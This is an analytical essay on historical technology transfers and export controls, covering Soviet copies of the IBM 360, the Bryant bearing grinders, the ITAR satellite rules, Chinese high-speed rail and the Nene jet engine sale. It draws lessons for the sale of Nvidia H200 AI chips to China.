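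The choice to copy IBM's 360 deserves only part of the blame, because the main shortage was of parts. In 1967 the Soviet Union could not mass-produce integrated circuits or the layered boards that connect them, and its magnetic disks were at an early stage. Any modern Soviet computer would have needed all of these, whoever designed it. The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) treats the BESM-6 as a sign that Soviet designs could come close to the Western state of the art but not pass it. A defender of the choice, in an account published by the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, claims that Soviet engineers already knew everything in the 360's architecture except its eight-bit byte, the unit in which the machine handled data. They needed the byte, by this account, to exchange information with a world that used IBM's machines.

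An independent line of computers might have kept Soviet designers more inventive but left their customers with less software. The designers would still have been short of circuits, so copying probably explains less of the fifteen-year lag than its critics think.

### The grinding machines from Vermont

The Bryant company of Springfield, Vermont, made machines that ground the tracks inside miniature ball bearings. Such bearings can be used in the gyroscopes that sense how a missile is turning. The US government blocked a Soviet order for several dozen of the machines in 1961, after objections from Congress and the Pentagon, but approved the sale of 164 in 1972. By the end of the decade, the Soviet SS-18 and SS-19 missiles looked accurate enough to threaten American missiles in their silos, and critics linked that accuracy to the sale.

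The best-known version of the charge is in Sutton's *The Best Enemy Money Can Buy*, whose chapter on the Soviet missile threat has a section on American bearings. Sutton also credits Western help for Soviet rockets, jet engines and aircraft. Because the book explains nearly every Soviet success this way, it is little use for deciding which transfers mattered.

The timing counts against a large effect. The SS-18 and SS-19 began flight tests around 1973, and their guidance systems must have existed on paper well before that. Soviet factories still had to install the American grinders, learn to use them, and build the new bearings into gyroscopes and the gyroscopes into missiles. The grinders could have improved later versions or made good bearings cheaper to produce in quantity, but they cannot explain the original designs.

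A missile also misses for many reasons apart from its gyroscopes, including errors in its accelerometers, its computer and the map of the Earth's gravity, and the wind during re-entry. Independent errors combine as

total error = √(gyroscope error² + all other errors²)

Suppose the gyroscopes alone would put a warhead 200 metres off target and all other sources of error would put it 346 metres off. If these errors are independent, the total is about 400 metres. Better bearings that halved the gyroscope error to 100 metres would reduce the total only to about 360. The sale could have transformed Soviet accuracy only if the gyroscopes had been the largest source of error and their bearings the main cause of that error.

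Moscow also had other ways to get good bearings. It could buy grinders from another country, as defenders of the sale pointed out, or make bearings on worse machines and keep only the best. Sorting bearings this way is wasteful, but feasible for a missile force that needs only a few thousand gyroscopes. Missile accuracy had caused the alarm, but in 1985 the CIA lowered its estimate of how accurate the SS-19 was. The grinders may still have helped, but nobody outside the Soviet missile industry has shown how much, so this case cannot support a strong claim either way.

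### American satellites and their European competitors

In the satellite case, by contrast, Washington tightened its rules and American manufacturers lost business. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. Insurers demanded an explanation, and engineers from the American satellite makers allegedly helped the Chinese launch company find the cause. Congress feared that the advice would improve Chinese missiles, and in 1998 it put commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons, effective March 1999. The American companies were selling satellites, but the leak that worried Congress was know-how about a rocket they had not built.

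Between 1995 and 1999, American manufacturers won 75 percent of the world's contracts for commercial geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth. In the first seven months of 2000 they won 38 percent, Via Satellite (2000) reported. The Space Review, which counted over different years, put their average share at 83 percent before 1999 and 50 percent after it. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising satellites with no American parts, which American rules therefore did not cover.

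Companies told a 2007 government review that licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or 17 percent of the industry's foreign sales and about 1 percent of its total revenue. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, summarises this review and a second one published in 2014, and argues that both blamed the export rules too much. The American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005, but it was recovering by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, before the government eased the rules in November 2014.

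Hoffner adds that the fall coincided with the collapse of the telecommunications boom, which bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. By 2013, Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had scrapped its line of satellites sold as free of American parts. The State Department found that the line's most profitable model had always contained American components, which suppliers had exported without a licence.

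Hoffner points out that the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually three years or more after the order. The sales of 1996–1998 therefore reflect orders from the early 1990s, when satellites were also under ITAR, which weakens their use as a supposedly unrestricted baseline. But the same delay means that the bad years from 2002 to 2005 reflect orders placed from about 1999 to 2002, just after the rules changed, and new contracts fell in 2000, before the worst of the telecommunications bust. The rules probably did reduce American firms' sales for something under a decade, but they did not give European makers a lasting lead.

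The rules were meant to slow China, but nobody has settled how much they did. China could no longer launch American satellites or buy American parts for its own, yet it launched its first test satellite for a navigation system in 2000. Hoffner calls for more research on this question.

### High-speed trains in China

In 2003 the Chinese government decided to build a fast railway from Beijing to Shanghai, but Chinese companies lacked the capacity to do it. Zhang Shuguang, a railway ministry official, said that catching up alone might have taken more than a decade, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development*. The ministry decided to buy from foreign companies, and used the size of its orders to make them teach Chinese companies the technology as well. In 2004 China's two big train makers signed technology transfer contracts with Alstom, Siemens, Bombardier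 and Kawasaki. The contracts covered a complete line of technology, from engines and power transmission to signalling, according to Lin's *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation*.

Foreign and Chinese engineers at first designed the trains together and adapted them to Chinese conditions. By July 2010, a Chinese state research centre wrote in China Daily (2010) that the companies had grasped "part of the core technologies". The two train makers merged in 2015 to form CRRC, now the world's largest train builder. *International technology transfer and domestic innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2015) treats the abrupt decision of 2004 as a natural experiment and finds that patenting rose in the fields where foreign firms had transferred technology. The effect shows no sign of fading two decades after the decision.

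It is less clear what China would have done alone. Zhang had approved the purchases and had an interest in making the alternative look slow. Chinese engineers had already built their own train, the China Star, which passed 320 kilometres an hour in a test in 2002 before the ministry abandoned it. One fast test run does not show that they could have built a reliable fleet. But China also had a railway to build, the money to order hundreds of trains and few competing demands on its engineers, so it would probably have had good high-speed trains eventually. The transfer brought them forward by perhaps five to ten years, during which China built much of its network.

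The firms that sold railway technology earned large contracts but gained a competitor. ITIF's *Heading Off Track* (2021) argues that the damage continues because the few foreign firms in the business have lost sales that would have paid for research. Supporters of H200 sales also argue that revenue pays for research, but in the railway case this argument counts against having sold.

### What went with a lasting effect

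| Case | What moved | Could the receiver build on it? | Did access continue? | How long the effect lasted | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nene and Derwent engines, 1946–1948 | 55 finished engines, no manufacturing rights | Yes, after struggling with metals | No, Britain stopped in 1948 | About two years' gain, mostly gone by the mid-1950s | Whether it delayed Soviet axial engines |
| IBM System/360, from the late 1960s | Manuals, design information and a few machines | Partly, for lack of good circuits | Only by copying | A lag that the CIA expected to double by the late 1980s | Whether the copying or the circuits caused it |
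| Bryant grinders, 1972 | 164 machine tools | Probably | One large order | Unknown | Whether the grinders improved accuracy at all |
| Satellite rules, from 1999 | Nothing: Washington refused parts and data | Yes, European firms already made satellites | No | Under ten years | How much the telecommunications bust explains |
| High-speed rail, from 2004 | Trains, designs, training and joint work | Yes, with huge home orders | Yes, for years | More than twenty years so far | How fast China would have gone alone |

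The rail case combined know-how, an able receiver and continued access, and it had by far the most lasting effect. But five cases are too few to tell which of these conditions mattered, especially when all three occur in the same case. Comparisons within some of the cases are more useful for this.

Within the rail programme, the German brake manufacturer Knorr-Bremse did not have to hand over its technology. A special arrangement with the government let it open a wholly owned factory in Suzhou, and it went on to supply 80 percent of the brake components on Chinese fast trains, ChinaFile reported. The buyers, the market and the years were the same as for the rest of the train, but foreign engineers taught Chinese ones to make the engines and carriages, not the brakes. This is only one component, and brakes may be harder to make, but the case supports the idea that product sales alone leave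 a buyer dependent.

The Ryad computers help test how much the receiver's ability matters, because the designers of different models had access to similar information about IBM's machines. East Germany's ES-1040 loaded an unmodified IBM operating system and ran programs without trouble. Hungarian users failed to run an IBM program on the ES-1020, a smaller model developed in the Soviet Union and Bulgaria. The CIA also noticed that the computer plant in Kazan produced better engineering than the one in Yerevan.

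The Nene sale shows that a buyer can work out the seller's know-how for itself if it is willing to make the effort. George Wigg, the Labour MP who defended the sale in 1953, told Parliament that the engineers he had consulted all regarded know-how as the real secret, and that the Russians could not get it by owning the engine. Soviet engineers got it through trial and error, ruining many turbine blades. They had thousands of hours of practice on each engine, an urgent military need and a state willing to spend whatever it took. China's chip industry also has an urgent military need and a state willing to spend that way, but it has far fewer opportunities to practise on lithography scanners.

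In 1976 a Pentagon task force led by Fred Bucy, an executive at the chip company Texas Instruments, ranked the ways technology moved to rivals by how effective they were. It put complete factories and licences that came with teaching near the top, and sales of finished products near the bottom. The cases here broadly fit this ranking, except for the Nene, because most of its design could be learned from the engine itself.

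### Did the Cold War controls slow the Soviet Union?

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on sales to communist countries through a committee known as CoCom. In the 1980s many people in Washington thought that a lot of restricted technology was still reaching the Soviet Union and helping to arm it. *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Senator William Proxmire complaining that the Soviets got technologies for "next to nothing" after America had spent tens of billions of dollars on them.

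The broader evidence gives little sign that the controls or the leaks changed the overall course of Soviet technology. In the 1970s the British economists Ronald Amann, Julian Cooper and Robert Davies led a comparison of individual technologies in Soviet and Western industry, which found that in most of them the gap had not narrowed substantially in 15 to 20 years. That period included years of tighter restriction as well as détente, when the Soviet Union bought Western factories and machines on a large scale.

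A steady gap between Soviet and Western technology could have two explanations. One is that the main obstacles were inside the Soviet economy, where managers gained little from introducing new products and a good design could wait years for good parts. If so, export controls made little difference. The other is that the West was advancing quickly, and the Soviet Union would have narrowed the gap without controls. Comparing gaps cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody can observe how the Soviet Union would have done without CoCom.

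The CIA's work on Ryad suggests that both are partly right. In 1973 the agency reported that Moscow had acquired much Western technology and machinery for making integrated circuits despite CoCom's rules, and still could not mass-produce the circuits well. But it also judged that more Western help would be critical to how quickly the Soviet Union could produce reliable Ryads. Moscow was then trying to buy complete automated plants for making circuits, disk drives and magnetic tape. Refusing to sell it those plants would have hurt it more than refusing to sell it finished computers, of which it had imported only about 200 from the West.

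In civil aviation, the leader's advantage often shrank without any such transfer. A chapter by the National Academies, America's scientific advisory body, calls aircraft technology "a perishable commodity" because product sales, patents, licences and publications spread know-how through the industry, so no firm can hold a lead indefinitely. In such an industry, refusing a sale preserves a lead for a few years at best, which helps only if the refusing country uses that time to develop something better.

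### The transfers that people forget

Britain sold the Soviet Union two types of jet engine in the same months, the Nene and, in larger numbers, the Derwent. People remember the Nene because MiG-15s powered by engines based on it shot down American bombers. The Derwent's later history is little known outside aviation history. Soviet factories built about 860 copies, used them in several little-known fighters, and stopped around 1950 because engines based on the Nene were better. A general lesson drawn from the Nene would be much more alarming than one drawn from the Derwent.

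Selective memory can make lasting effects look much more common than they are. Suppose 10 of 100 transfers of advanced technology to rivals gave the receiver a lasting advantage. Writers remember 9 of those 10, because something striking followed, but only 9 of the other 90. Half of the 18 remembered cases then had lasting effects, when the true figure is one in ten.

Refusals are also remembered selectively. The campaign against exporting the Comet's engines is almost forgotten because the Soviets built their own. The 1961 refusal to sell Bryant grinders is remembered mainly as background to the 1972 approval. But satellite manufacturers had trade associations, lobbyists and a slogan, "ITAR-free", and the story that the rules ruined them outlasted their loss of market share.

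The five cases in the table share this bias, since they are the ones people cite in arguments about export controls. They illustrate how a transfer could have lasting effects but can't be used to estimate how often that happens. To get a fairer sample, researchers would start with a list of approved and refused export licences and trace what followed each one, even if nothing happened.

### A jet engine and an AI chip

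Rolls-Royce sold the Soviet Union 25 Nene jet engines, too few to equip an air force. Moscow valued them as models to copy, and five might have served that purpose nearly as well. A country that buys AI chips for computing power needs them in large numbers. One H200 is of almost no use to it, and 100,000 provide about ten times as much computing power as 10,000. A limit on quantity would therefore have done almost nothing to reduce the harm from the Nene sale, but it does a great deal to limit what a rival gains from H200s.

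An engineer can take a jet engine apart, measure each piece and analyse the metal to learn most of what has to be made. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors, etched in layers far thinner than a hair. Laboratories can photograph those layers to see how Nvidia arranged the circuits, but the photographs don't show the thousands of settings in TSMC's production process. SMIC would have to work those out for itself, as Soviet engineers did with turbine alloys. Soviet engineers could build the furnaces and presses they needed, but SMIC would still lack the lithography scanners.

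AI models are easier to copy than the chips they run on and, because of distillation, perhaps easier to copy than an engine. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads in AI vanish within months because software spreads so quickly, though this is truer of models than of hardware. If a Chinese company uses H200s to train a better model, it could also lose its lead over other developers through copying.

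Sales of chipmaking tools resemble the rail and grinder cases much more closely than sales of chips do. For Nvidia's software, the closest precedent is Ryad. A Chinese industry that ran CUDA programs on Huawei's chips would have to follow each new version of CUDA after Nvidia released it, as the Ryad designers followed IBM. The two cases would differ in two important ways. Chinese developers have been able to work with the original because Nvidia has been selling to China. Huawei could also fall back on CANN if following Nvidia proved too slow, whereas the Soviet Union had put nearly all its effort in general-purpose computers into the copy.
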